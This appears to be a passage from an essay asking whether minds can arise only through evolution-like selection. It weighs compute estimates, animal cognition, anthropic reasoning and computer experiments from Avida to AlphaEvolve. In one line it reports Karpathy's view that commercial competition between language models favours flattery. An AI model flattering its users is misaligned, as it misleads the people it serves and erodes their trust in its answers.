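Later estimates allow faster rates. The physicist David MacKay calculated in 2003 that sexual reproduction can raise the limit from about one bit per generation to roughly the square root of the number of positions in the genome, because it brings together good variants from different parents. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022), Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik prove a very general upper limit, the population size multiplied by the cost of selection. For 10,000 individuals and a cost of 0.01, the limit is on the order of 100 bits per generation. They measure information by how far selection moves the whole population from where chance alone would have left it, and the amount that specifies an individual's genes or traits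 can be much smaller. They also show that maintaining information takes a lot of selection when it depends on a single position in the genome, but little when it is spread thinly over many.

All these limits are low by machine learning standards. Dawid and LeCun estimate that a single training sample can give a network millions of bits, though the network keeps only part of them. If selection has a special power to produce minds, that power doesn't come from taking in information quickly.

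### The cost of rerunning evolution

Selection made up for its slowness by acting on an enormous number of animals. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to repeat what their nervous systems did. By her estimate, matching all the animals alive at a typical moment would take about 10²⁵ operations per second, most of them for creatures about as simple as nematode worms. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons evolved, this comes to about 10⁴¹ operations.

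The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ is 200 trillion times larger. At the peak efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, that many operations would take more energy than the world now uses in 100 million years.

Rerunning evolution could take even more computation than Cotra estimated. The estimate covers only the activity of nervous systems and leaves out the bodies, weather, food and predators that would also have to be simulated. Evolution may also have been lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have pointed out that even if evolution produced intelligence on hardly any planets, we would still find ourselves on one where it did.

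There are stronger reasons to think engineers could manage with much less computation. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and most of those worms did nothing to bring it closer. Engineers can aim at the ability they want and start from designs that already work. Cotra treated 10⁴¹ operations as close to an upper limit and gave it a weight of only 10% in her forecast. At the other extreme, she estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood. Grok 4's training used about 500 times as many, though a child, unlike a new network, starts with what evolution put into the genome.

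These two estimates differ by 17 powers of ten, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement about how much computation is needed. If building intelligence requires something close to a full rerun of evolution, nobody will have enough computing power for a very long time, and the selection view will be right in practice. But Cotra's estimate can't support the claim that building intelligence is impossible in principle, because it is an estimate of how much computation a working method would need.

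## Evidence from animal and human evolution

If human minds differ from ape minds only in degree, engineers would have less of evolution to repeat, because they could reach human intelligence by enlarging and refining a machine as clever as an ape. If humans have an ability that apes lack altogether, engineers would still have to find out how it works.

### Darwin's claim

Charles Darwin argued for the first possibility in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He wrote that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals is "certainly one of degree and not of kind", though he also thought it immense. He imagined that an ape judging its own case fairly would admit that it could plan a raid on a garden and crack nuts with a stone, but could not shape the stone into a tool. Even so, Darwin found memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason in other animals, at least in rudimentary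 form. He suggested that any powers peculiar to humans, such as abstraction, might be by-products of other advanced faculties and of long use of language.

Darwin underrated apes in at least one respect, their ability to make stone tools. In the 1990s a bonobo named Kanzi, after watching a person do it, learned to strike sharp flakes from stones and cut a cord with them. But much of Darwin's evidence consisted of anecdotes, such as one about a baboon that mixed mud to throw at an officer who had teased it.

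Gradual descent also doesn't settle by itself whether humans differ from apes only in degree. Birds descend by small steps from dinosaurs that couldn't fly, but those dinosaurs wouldn't have become birds just by having more of the traits they already had. Showing that humans differ only in degree requires looking at what changed as they evolved.

### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has looked for such changes in the number of cells in the brain. *All brains are made of this* describes her method. Researchers grind preserved brain tissue in a salty detergent that breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. They mix the nuclei evenly into a known volume of liquid, count the nuclei in a few small samples, and multiply to estimate the total. A stain that marks only the nuclei of neurons distinguishes them from those of other cells. If a millionth of the liquid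 holds 1,000 nuclei and 500 take the stain, the tissue had a billion cells, half of them neurons.

According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and 16 billion of them, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. That share is ordinary for a mammal. Gorilla and orangutan brains have about a third as many neurons in total as human brains do, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

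Primates pack neurons unusually tightly. A capybara's brain and a rhesus monkey's both weigh roughly 80 grams, but the monkey's has about four times as many neurons. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, Herculano-Houzel and her co-authors report that the human brain follows the same rules as other primate brains. It is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. Its weight and the share of its neurons in the cortex are what would be expected of a primate brain with that many neurons.

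But the total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure. Of these, 251 billion were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and only about 6 billion were elsewhere. This suggests that neurons in the cortex matter most. Yet Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014), using a different counting method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, roughly twice as many as a person.

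Human neuron counts are also less certain than they look. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, finds that existing studies support anything from 61 to 99 billion. Even 61 billion would be about twice the number in a gorilla, so the comparison with apes still holds. A change in the brain's proportions may matter too. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, which is important in planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans but 17% in chimpanzees. Those percentages originated with the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann in the early twentieth century.

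Selection can change the number of neurons in a brain. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, compared guppies from lines bred for large or small brains. The brains differed by more than 15% in relative mass, and the larger brains had correspondingly more neurons. The lines had also differed in earlier tests of cognitive ability.

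All this is good evidence that the step from ape to human needed no new kind of brain tissue. It is much weaker evidence about minds, because a count of neurons doesn't show how they are connected, and two computers with the same chips can run quite different programs.

### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue against Darwin that the continuity between human and animal bodies hides a deep discontinuity between their minds. Many animals can learn that two things look alike, but Penn and colleagues think only people can reason systematically about relations between relations. For example, a person can compare an atom to the solar system because electrons are to the nucleus as planets are to the sun.

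A standard test is relational matching. The animal sees a sample card with two identical pictures, AA, and has to choose between BB and CD. The right answer is BB, which shares no picture with the sample, so the animal has to match the relation "same" instead of the pictures.

In 2001 Joël Fagot, Edward Wasserman and Michael Young trained two baboons on a version with 16 pictures per display. The baboons learned to match all-same displays with all-same displays and all-different with all-different, even when the sample pictures were new to them. But later tests with fewer pictures and with mixed displays suggested that they were judging how varied a display was. Entropy measures this variety:

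entropy = −(sum over the kinds of picture of p × log₂ p)

Here p is the share of the display that each kind of picture takes up. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0, and 16 different ones have an entropy of 4 bits. Two pictures have an entropy of 0 if they match and 1 bit if they differ, so an animal that relies on variety has a much smaller difference to detect. Penn and colleagues conclude that the baboons compared amounts of variety without grasping sameness as a relation. Some chimpanzees pass with two pictures, mostly after people have taught them to use tokens as symbols.

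Penn and colleagues make a similar argument about causes. In a 2006 experiment by Amanda Seed and colleagues, eight rooks had to pull food out of a clear tube without letting it drop into a trap. Seven learned to do so and also succeeded with a modified tube. The researchers then gave them tubes in which the familiar trap's appearance no longer helped, and only one bird succeeded. If the others had understood that unsupported things fall, the new tubes should have been easy for them.

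The journal printed replies alongside the article, and most were vigorously opposed, according to *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (2008), a blog post by the biologist Deric Bownds. Several cited dolphins and birds. In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, Suddendorf (2008) argues that the gap looks sharp because all our closest relatives are extinct. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, the scale from chimpanzee to human might have no obvious break. This is plausible, but it can't be tested on extinct species. Suddendorf agrees that psychologists should still find out which traits are uniquely human.

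Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might show more relational thought if they had the experiences that prepare children for it. He and Russian colleagues reported some evidence for this in 2015. Two hooded crows, trained only to match cards by colour, shape or number, went on to match pairs by their relation more than three-quarters of the time, with no further training. Two crows is a small sample, and sceptics have proposed simpler explanations, but the crows could not have relied much on how varied the pictures were, because each pair had only two.

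Language may also account for part of the gap. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) accepts that animals don't handle such relations as people do, but asks whether external symbols, such as words, are responsible for the difference. Stella Christie and Dedre Gentner found that children under four usually fail relational matching too, but do better after hearing the words "same" and "different" applied to the cards. If words make that much difference, part of what separates us from apes is something we learn from other people.

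Present evidence suggests that at least some animals can reason about relations, but that people do it far more readily and widely. Penn and colleagues' abstract itself refers to a discontinuity "in the degree" to which species approximate these abilities.

Even if they are entirely right that apes and people differ in kind, their argument does little to support the selection view, because machines might also be able to acquire what apes lack. They describe what is special about people by comparing it with a physical symbol system, Allen Newell's term for a machine that builds and rearranges symbols according to rules. So the ability they think apes lack is one that computer scientists had already tried to build. Keith Holyoak, one of the three, had worked with John Hummel on a neural-network model that finds analogies. In 2023 he, Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu reported that the language model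 GPT-3 matched or beat students on several kinds of analogy problem. That result is disputed, because other researchers found that GPT-3 did much worse when they altered the problems.

### Crows and octopuses

Humans and chimpanzees inherited most of their intelligence from a common ancestor, so they are nearly a single case of intelligence evolving. Crows and octopuses are separate cases. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) puts our last common ancestor with crows at about 300 million years ago. The ancestor we share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system.

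From that start, octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. Divers have filmed them carrying coconut shells to hide in later. A New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food from the bottom of a vertical tube. Researchers have since seen wild crows of her species routinely bend twigs, so Betty may have been applying a habit instead of inventing a solution.

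Their brains have very different layouts. Much of a mammal's cortex consists of six layers, whereas most of the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists of clusters. About two-thirds of an octopus's roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms. In February 2025, *Science* published three studies of how the bird and mammal arrangements arose, and they suggest a mixture of inheritance and reinvention:

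- Fernando García-Moreno's group in the Basque Country followed the growth of sensory circuits in chickens, geckos and mice. Circuits that do similar work in the adult brain came from different regions of the embryo's brain, and their neurons formed at different times. The group concluded that birds and mammals had evolved these circuits separately.
- Henrik Kaessmann's group in Heidelberg compared gene activity in individual brain cells of chickens and other vertebrates. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, had changed little, whereas many excitatory neurons had diverged.
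- Stein Aerts's group in Leuven compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. Some excitatory neurons in birds closely matched types in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

Intelligent behaviour doesn't require a six-layered cortex, which gives some support to the idea that a machine needn't copy the human brain. But bird and mammal circuits evolved from many of the same inherited cells and work in similar ways. This could mean that few designs work well and that evolution repeatedly arrives at them. All of these examples use living neurons, so we can't tell from them how many designs would work in silicon.

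Shulman and Bostrom add that a crow's brain may do clever things by methods that could never be extended to human-level intelligence. Similarly, chess programs beat every human player, but nobody can turn one into a general thinker by enlarging it.

### If evolution could do it

People who think intelligence can be engineered argue from these facts. In a 2010 version of the argument that Shulman and Bostrom quote, the philosopher David Chalmers reasons that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, so people can probably produce it too, before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already made a comparison with flight in the 1970s. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane.

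The first step is hard to deny without invoking a miracle, but the comparison doesn't give enough support for the second. Evolution produced bacteria more than three billion years ago, and chemists still haven't made one from simple chemicals.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments for the second step. The first is that engineers might run something like evolution on fast computers, though a straightforward rerun would require far too much computing. The second is that if blind evolution found intelligence without much difficulty, the problem can't be extremely hard for people who can plan ahead. Both arguments assume that evolution did find intelligence without much difficulty. Our existence may not be evidence of this at all, even though it seems to prove it.

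### Counting only the successes

Suppose a galaxy has a billion planets with life, and we want to know whether intelligence is common, evolving on one planet in ten, or rare, evolving on one in a million.

| | Intelligence is common | Intelligence is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Planets where it evolves | 100 million | 1,000 |
| Chance that a randomly chosen planet has it | 10% | 0.0001% |
| Share of civilisations that find it evolved on their own planet | 100% | 100% |

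An outsider who picked one planet at random and found intelligent life there would have strong evidence that intelligence is common, because the finding is 100,000 times as likely if intelligence is common as if it is rare. We, however, did not pick Earth at random; we are asking the question here because intelligence evolved here. Every civilisation would find intelligence on its own planet, whether intelligence is common or rare. So if we started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, we should apparently still think so.

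An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because some observations can only be made where someone exists to make them. Shulman and Bostrom use an extreme example, in which intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

Philosophers disagree about whether the bias removes all the evidence. The reasoning above follows the self-sampling assumption, that we should think of ourselves as a random member of some group of observers, such as all evolved civilisations. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, that our own existence favours theories on which more observers like us exist. In the example, there are 100,000 times as many civilisations if intelligence is common, so this assumption restores the outsider's odds of 100,000 to 1. A serious objection is that anyone who accepts it and gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers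 like us would have to become certain that we live in one.

The physicist Daniel Whitmire raises a different objection to the selection effect, in a debate about the origin of life. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), he argues that Earth before life was no different from any other suitable planet, so we may treat it as typical and count what happened next as evidence. But nobody chose Earth for study before life began, and if life had failed here we would not be discussing it, and even if he is right, Earth is only one data point.

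Crows are better evidence, because our existence didn't require them. Suppose that half of all planets with a civilisation also have crow-like intelligence on a separate branch of life if such intelligence evolves easily, but only one in 1,000 do if it is very hard to evolve. Finding crows on Earth then multiplies the odds that it evolves easily by 500. On the self-sampling assumption, this makes it unlikely that evolving a crow's nervous system from a simple one took extraordinary luck.

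The same evidence doesn't show how likely the earlier or later steps were. Crows, octopuses and people all inherited nerve cells from the same worm-like ancestor, and the evolution of that ancestor may have been the unlikely step. Eyes similarly evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once that we know of. Shulman, in slides on the subject, leaves three possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the last step from crow or chimpanzee to human may be hard, or our common ancestor may have had a kind of brain that was unusually easy to extend.

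The absence of a second clever species isn't strong evidence that the last step was hard, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from doing so, and humans have outlived every other hominin.

### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter noted in 1983 that humans appeared after a large part of Earth's habitable period had passed. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, he argued, we should expect to be on a younger planet. It would be a strange coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable, since biology and the lifetime of a star have no obvious connection. Carter thought it more likely that intelligence usually takes far longer than planets allow. In that case, only lucky planets produce it at all, and they tend to do so late.

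His model assumes that a few hard steps, each very unlikely in the time available, had to happen in order. A step with a small, constant chance per year is equally likely to fall in any century, if it happens at all. On planets where every step succeeds, their dates are therefore like points scattered at random along a line, and on average they divide it into equal parts:

average date of step m out of n = habitable period × m ÷ (n + 1)

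If the last step was the appearance of humans, 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, the best fit is four steps, since the last of four would on average fall four-fifths of the way through. The spacing doesn't depend on how hard each step was, so it isn't evidence about whether a step would normally take ten billion years or a trillion.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These steps are considered improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues suggest that earlier or parallel cases may have died out without leaving fossils, or that the first success may have taken over the available niche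 or changed the planet so that no second one could begin.

A trait that seems to have evolved only once may also have evolved in lineages that died out without our knowing. Biologists long believed that complex cells had only once turned captured bacteria into the permanent structures that carry out photosynthesis. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had apparently done the same with different bacteria about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, so if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

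Mills and colleagues attribute the late appearance of humans to the slow rise of oxygen. Humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the past 400 million years, or about 9% of Earth's history. They don't claim to have refuted Carter's model, and the rise of oxygen doesn't explain why humans took roughly another 400 million years to appear.

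Andrew Watson, an Earth scientist at Exeter, accepts part of the criticism. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, adds delays during which the planet had to change before the next step could occur:

average date of the last step = (n × habitable period + total delay) ÷ (n + 1)

If the habitable period is 5.7 billion years and delays take up 1.5 billion of it, humans would appear after an average of 4.3 billion years with two steps and 4.65 billion with three. They appeared after about 4.6 billion, so Watson concludes that there were two or three steps. He counts the emergence of humans as one of them because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. Astronomers may be able to help decide between the two accounts, since planets with oxygen-rich air produced by life should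 be common if Mills and colleagues are right and almost never found if Watson is.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats our late arrival as only weak evidence that life seldom develops intelligence, but suggests that the conclusion may hold no matter how broadly or narrowly intelligence is defined.

Engineers could skip most of the proposed steps anyway. Computers run on electricity, so their builders don't need to invent photosynthesis or the complex cell. Only hard steps in the evolution of brains and behaviour are relevant to building intelligent machines, and Shulman and Bostrom calculate from the model that at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) proposes symbolic language as a bottleneck comparable to the genetic code. If language was the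 difficult part, engineers have another advantage over evolution, because people have already invented language and written down an enormous amount of it.

### From apes to machines

This evidence doesn't put machines on the same scale as animals. Apes and people share an ancestor, nearly all their genes, the same types of neuron and the need to eat. A language model inherited none of these. Even if Darwin was right about apes, a machine might lack something that every ape has, and making the machine larger wouldn't necessarily supply it. Machines also don't necessarily lack whatever apes lack, if Penn and colleagues are right that apes lack something.

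Every mind before the computer age evolved, but that is also poor evidence that selection is the only way to make one, because nothing else on Earth could have made one then. In 1900 a naturalist could have made a stronger case that controlled, powered, heavier-than-air flight could only evolve. Such flight had evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while engineers had built only gliders and unpiloted models that nobody could steer. Three years later the Wright brothers flew a machine with propellers, which no flying animal has.

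## Experiments that run selection inside computers

Researchers have run selection on computers for decades. Their experiments test the looser version of the view that minds come only from selection, the version that doesn't require living things. They also show how much people have to supply before selection produces anything useful.

### Assembling parts or searching for them

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts two routes to a machine as smart as a person. In one, which he calls the manual approach, researchers discover the parts that intelligence needs and then work out how to combine them. He lists dozens of parts already invented, such as world models and planning algorithms, and asks how many are still missing. Combining them may be even harder, because a part may work well with some parts and badly with others, and it is hard to tell which of a hundred interacting parts made the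 machine fail. LeCun's six-module plan is an example of this approach.

On the other route, researchers write an AI-generating algorithm, a search that produces the intelligent system. It would search for the network's architecture, its learning rule, and the environments in which it learns. Clune considers the environments the hardest part, and in 2019 hardly anyone was working on them. He thinks this route is more likely to succeed first, though he is very unsure.

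Clune calls this "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution has already produced human minds. But that success doesn't show that a second attempt would probably succeed, because we could only have evolved on a planet where the first one did (an observation selection effect). Clune also admits that evolution took an unfathomable amount of computation, and he hopes researchers can reproduce whatever made it succeed with much less.

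His other argument comes from the history of the field. Programmers first tried to write computer vision by hand. Then they designed detectors for edges and textures and let a program learn how to combine them. From about 2012 they let networks learn the whole task, which worked better. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, finds the same pattern in chess, Go and speech recognition in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He says researchers keep building their own knowledge into machines, which helps for a while, but simpler methods do better once computers become fast enough. He names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. He thinks people should write only these methods and let them find the good solutions.

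This supports Clune's case against the manual approach, but it offers very little support for the strict selection view, because engineers build the methods Sutton describes. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 searched millions of positions a second, which involves no breeding or dying, and a grandmaster also helped its makers tune how it scored those positions.

### Whether pretraining can replace evolution

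Most companies that make language models think they have learned Sutton's lesson. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and it gets better with more computation. Sutton is not so sure, and he explained why in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy (2025) summarised and answered him a few days later in *Animals vs Ghosts*.

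According to Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, Sutton objects to training on text because people wrote all of it, it will run out, and animals don't learn by having someone dictate the right action at each moment. Sutton, who said that "if we understood a squirrel, we'd be almost done," wants a machine that learns from the start by acting in the world. He opposes pretraining even as preparation for that. As evidence he cites the game of Go, where AlphaZero, which never saw a human game, beat AlphaGo, which began by imitating people.

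Karpathy replies that a squirrel doesn't start from scratch either. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes because evolution prepared its brain. It couldn't do this if it had to begin with random twitches, as a new reinforcement learning system does. Artificial networks also need preparation, and since nobody is going to rerun evolution, engineers pretrain them on internet data. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution."

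Karpathy's comparison between pretraining and evolution is helpful but inexact. He writes as though DNA held starting values for the billions of parameters in a brain, but a genome is far too small to store them. A zebra inherits a way of growing a working brain, whereas pretraining supplies the weights themselves. Pretraining also relies on text written by people with evolved minds, and evolution had nothing similar to draw on. A defender of the selection view can fairly say that the model uses the results of selection, though its engineers still didn't have to repeat the process.

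Karpathy calls language models ghosts, because they imitate what people have written and have no animal's body or drives. He thinks further training might make them more like animals, or they might remain as different from animals as planes are from birds. In *The space of minds*, a post from November 2025, he attributes the difference to what shaped them. Animals faced many dangers at once, and failure could kill them. Models go through what he calls commercial evolution, in which companies compare versions by how many people keep using them. This favours flattery. He explains models' uneven abilities, such as failing to count the letters in a word, by the fact that failing a task "does not mean death". That explanation is a bit loose, because animals don't die from being unable to count letters either, and they are also bad at tasks their ancestors never faced. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*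 (2026) lists this unevenness, under the name "jagged intelligence", among the main themes of a talk he gave that year.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they made good use of computation but now depend on a finite supply of human knowledge. His main complaint is that their weights stop changing once people start using them. He doesn't object in principle to giving a machine prior knowledge, and expects people to copy robots that have already learned, so future robots won't have to learn from scratch. So neither man thinks engineers must repeat evolution, and they disagree mainly about whether human text is a good place to start.

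### Programs that evolved logic

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports one of the best-controlled experiments on selection in software. The researchers used Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves one instruction at a time, with occasional errors, and compete for processing time. They wrote the first program themselves. It had 50 instructions and could only copy itself.

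A program could speed itself up by performing logic functions on strings of 0s and 1s. Nine functions earned a speedup, and the hardest was EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree. Given 1100 and 1010, for example, it outputs 1001. The only logical instruction available was nand, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five nands in a suitable arrangement, along with instructions to move the data around. The speedup doubled with each additional nand that a function required, from a factor of 2 for the easiest functions to 32 for EQU.

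EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then changed the rewards:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

No single simpler function was essential, since for each one, some populations evolved EQU without it. But when none of them was rewarded, EQU never evolved. EQU depends on whether the number of 1s in each pair of bits is even, so a program that is partway there gets no feedback that it is closer. Parity functions are hard to evolve for a similar reason. Rewarding the simpler functions provided the missing feedback.

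The researchers also traced how one population reached EQU. The first program to perform it had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them left it unable to perform EQU. One step earlier, a mutation had disabled a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried that version. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the successful program, it could no longer perform EQU. An engineer who tested each change separately and kept only improvements would have rejected the mutation.

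A critic can object that the researchers led the programs to the result by rewarding intermediate steps. The researchers did choose the rewards, but they did not choose the route, which took between 51 and 721 mutational steps in different populations. Intermediate steps also helped animals evolve, since a patch of light-sensitive skin is useful long before there is an eye, but nobody had to arrange for those steps to be useful.

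### Copying without a goal

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues at Google and the University of Chicago removed the rewards altogether and did not measure how well any program did. They began with 131,072 strings of 64 random characters. Ten of the 256 possible characters were instructions in a very simple programming language, including some that copied a character from one place to another. In each round the computer paired the strings at random, joined each pair, ran the result as a single program and separated the halves again. The program could overwrite either half as it ran.

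In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Several controls helped to explain where they came from:

- When the researchers stopped after 128 rounds, a takeover had happened in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so the first replicators were rarely present at the start.
- When they planted one working replicator, it took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs. The others presumably failed because another program overwrote the replicator before it could spread.
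- When they removed random mutation and fixed the order of the pairings in advance, a takeover still happened in about half the runs.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another. Two years later, some of the same researchers partly withdrew this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a way of detecting a replicator as soon as it appeared, instead of waiting for a takeover. They ran a candidate with random partners five times in a row and checked whether most of its characters survived in the copies. This let them compare the soup with random guessing:

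| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs in the soup overwriting one another | 5 million |
| Random characters, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random characters in the mix that the soup writes just before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random characters, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but with the character 64 counted as an instruction | 94,000 |

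A program copies by reading at one position and writing at another. The character 64 makes it easier for these positions to start exactly 64 characters apart, the length of a program, so the copy lines up with the original. With the best mix, the soup needed about 53 times as many programs as random guessing to find a replicator. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators, though replicators need it to spread.

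Their random guesses had some help, however, because the people who chose the best mix knew what a replicator needs. The researchers also tried giving every character equal odds and changing each one with a probability of 1 in 100, about the rate at which the soup changes. The first replicator then took 440 million programs to appear, 88 times as many as in the soup. So the soup does better than untuned mutation at a similar rate, but worse than mutation tuned by people who understood the problem. Selection couldn't have produced the first replicator in either case, because selection needs copies and began only once something was making them.

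Whether replicators arose also depended heavily on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write by hand took 60 characters. They designed a variant in which 25 were enough. Planted replicators spread quickly in both languages, but none arose from random programs. Nobody yet knows how to predict which languages will produce replicators.

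### Whether people will write the learning algorithm

A program that copies itself is very different from one that learns, and Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, doubts that search will ever produce a program that learns. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he accepts that training will give a future machine knowledge nobody wrote down, but he expects people to write the procedure by which it learns. He compares the human genome to the code that programmers write and a human lifetime to training, so engineers take the place of evolution in his comparison.

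One reason he gave is that every learning algorithm his readers had heard of came from people, not from an automated search. Another is that search has to run each candidate many times, so it suits programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that labels photographs. By contrast, a single run of a learning algorithm may occupy a supercomputer for weeks, while the ideas behind the algorithm are fairly simple.

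*AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google, was an earlier, partial exception. It evolved whole learning algorithms from empty programs. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the right answer, and mutations inserted, removed or altered basic mathematical operations. The computer repeatedly took a small sample of the population, added a mutated copy of the best program in the sample and removed the oldest program in the population. The search found neural networks that train by gradient descent, though the researchers had supplied neither the networks nor the training method. At telling two kinds of small photograph apart, its best program was right about 84% of the time, against 82% for a simple hand-designed network.

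The search also adapted its programs to their tasks. When there was a risk of memorising the examples, the programs added noise in a way that resembles dropout, a method people had invented for the same purpose. When learning had to be fast, they took smaller steps over time. Most of this was rediscovery, though, and engineers already had far better networks. Byrnes had allowed for such exceptions but said that none he knew of had produced leading results.

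In October 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* a reinforcement learning rule that a machine had discovered. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes the formula that turns rewards into changes to the system. In their system, a second network did this by setting targets for an agent's outputs, based on the agent's actions and the rewards that followed. Some of those outputs had no predefined meaning, so the network could use them to track whatever helped. The researchers ran many agents in 57 Atari games and adjusted the second network so that agents following its targets earned more reward.

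The resulting rule beat the best hand-designed ones on the Atari games. It also did well on several sets of games not used in the search, and a version discovered in more varied environments did better still. Finding the Atari rule took about 600 million steps per game, which the researchers equated to about three ordinary experiments. This also weakens the argument that selection takes too much computation, because a search can use small tasks to find a rule that works on larger ones.

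The experiment gives less support to the view that selection is special, because Oh and colleagues improved their rule mainly by following gradients, as in ordinary training. They also designed the networks and chose to make some of the outputs predict future rewards.

Byrnes's conclusion could still prove correct, since people worked out backpropagation and the other procedures at the core of today's language models. He also discusses a harder case for his view. A trained language model can learn a new task from examples in its input without any change to its weights, and gradient descent found that ability without anyone writing it. Byrnes sets this case aside because he doesn't think this kind of learning will be enough for AGI. A person who works on a problem for a year keeps building on new ideas, and he thinks a model with fixed weights can't. If he is wrong about that, an automated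 search has already designed an important part of a general learner.

### Language models that propose the mutations

Most blind mutations bring no improvement. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to choose the changes instead. A person supplies a program and a way of scoring it. A language model reads earlier programs with their scores and suggests changes. The system then runs the new versions and keeps the promising ones as material for later suggestions.

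AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. As a control, the researchers ran a version that always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes. It did considerably worse, so AlphaEvolve's performance depended on accumulating improvements as well as on the language model's suggestions.

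In February 2026 another DeepMind group used AlphaEvolve to search for algorithms that learn to play games with hidden information, such as poker. AlphaEvolve produced new variants that beat strong hand-designed algorithms in most of the games the group tried. This is another exception to Byrnes's record, but only a partial one, because the search began with algorithms that people had written and the language model had been trained on a lot of text about them.

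Clune helped design the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that uses a language model to fix software and applies the same idea to itself. Jenny Zhang and colleagues described it in May 2025. The program picks a version of itself from an archive, looks at tasks that version failed, rewrites some of its code and tests the result. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a set of real software faults rose from 20% to 50%. It made much less progress when it kept only its latest version instead of an archive. This method is close to what Lehman and colleagues call diversify-and-filter. The language model never changed, so selection improved only the code around it.

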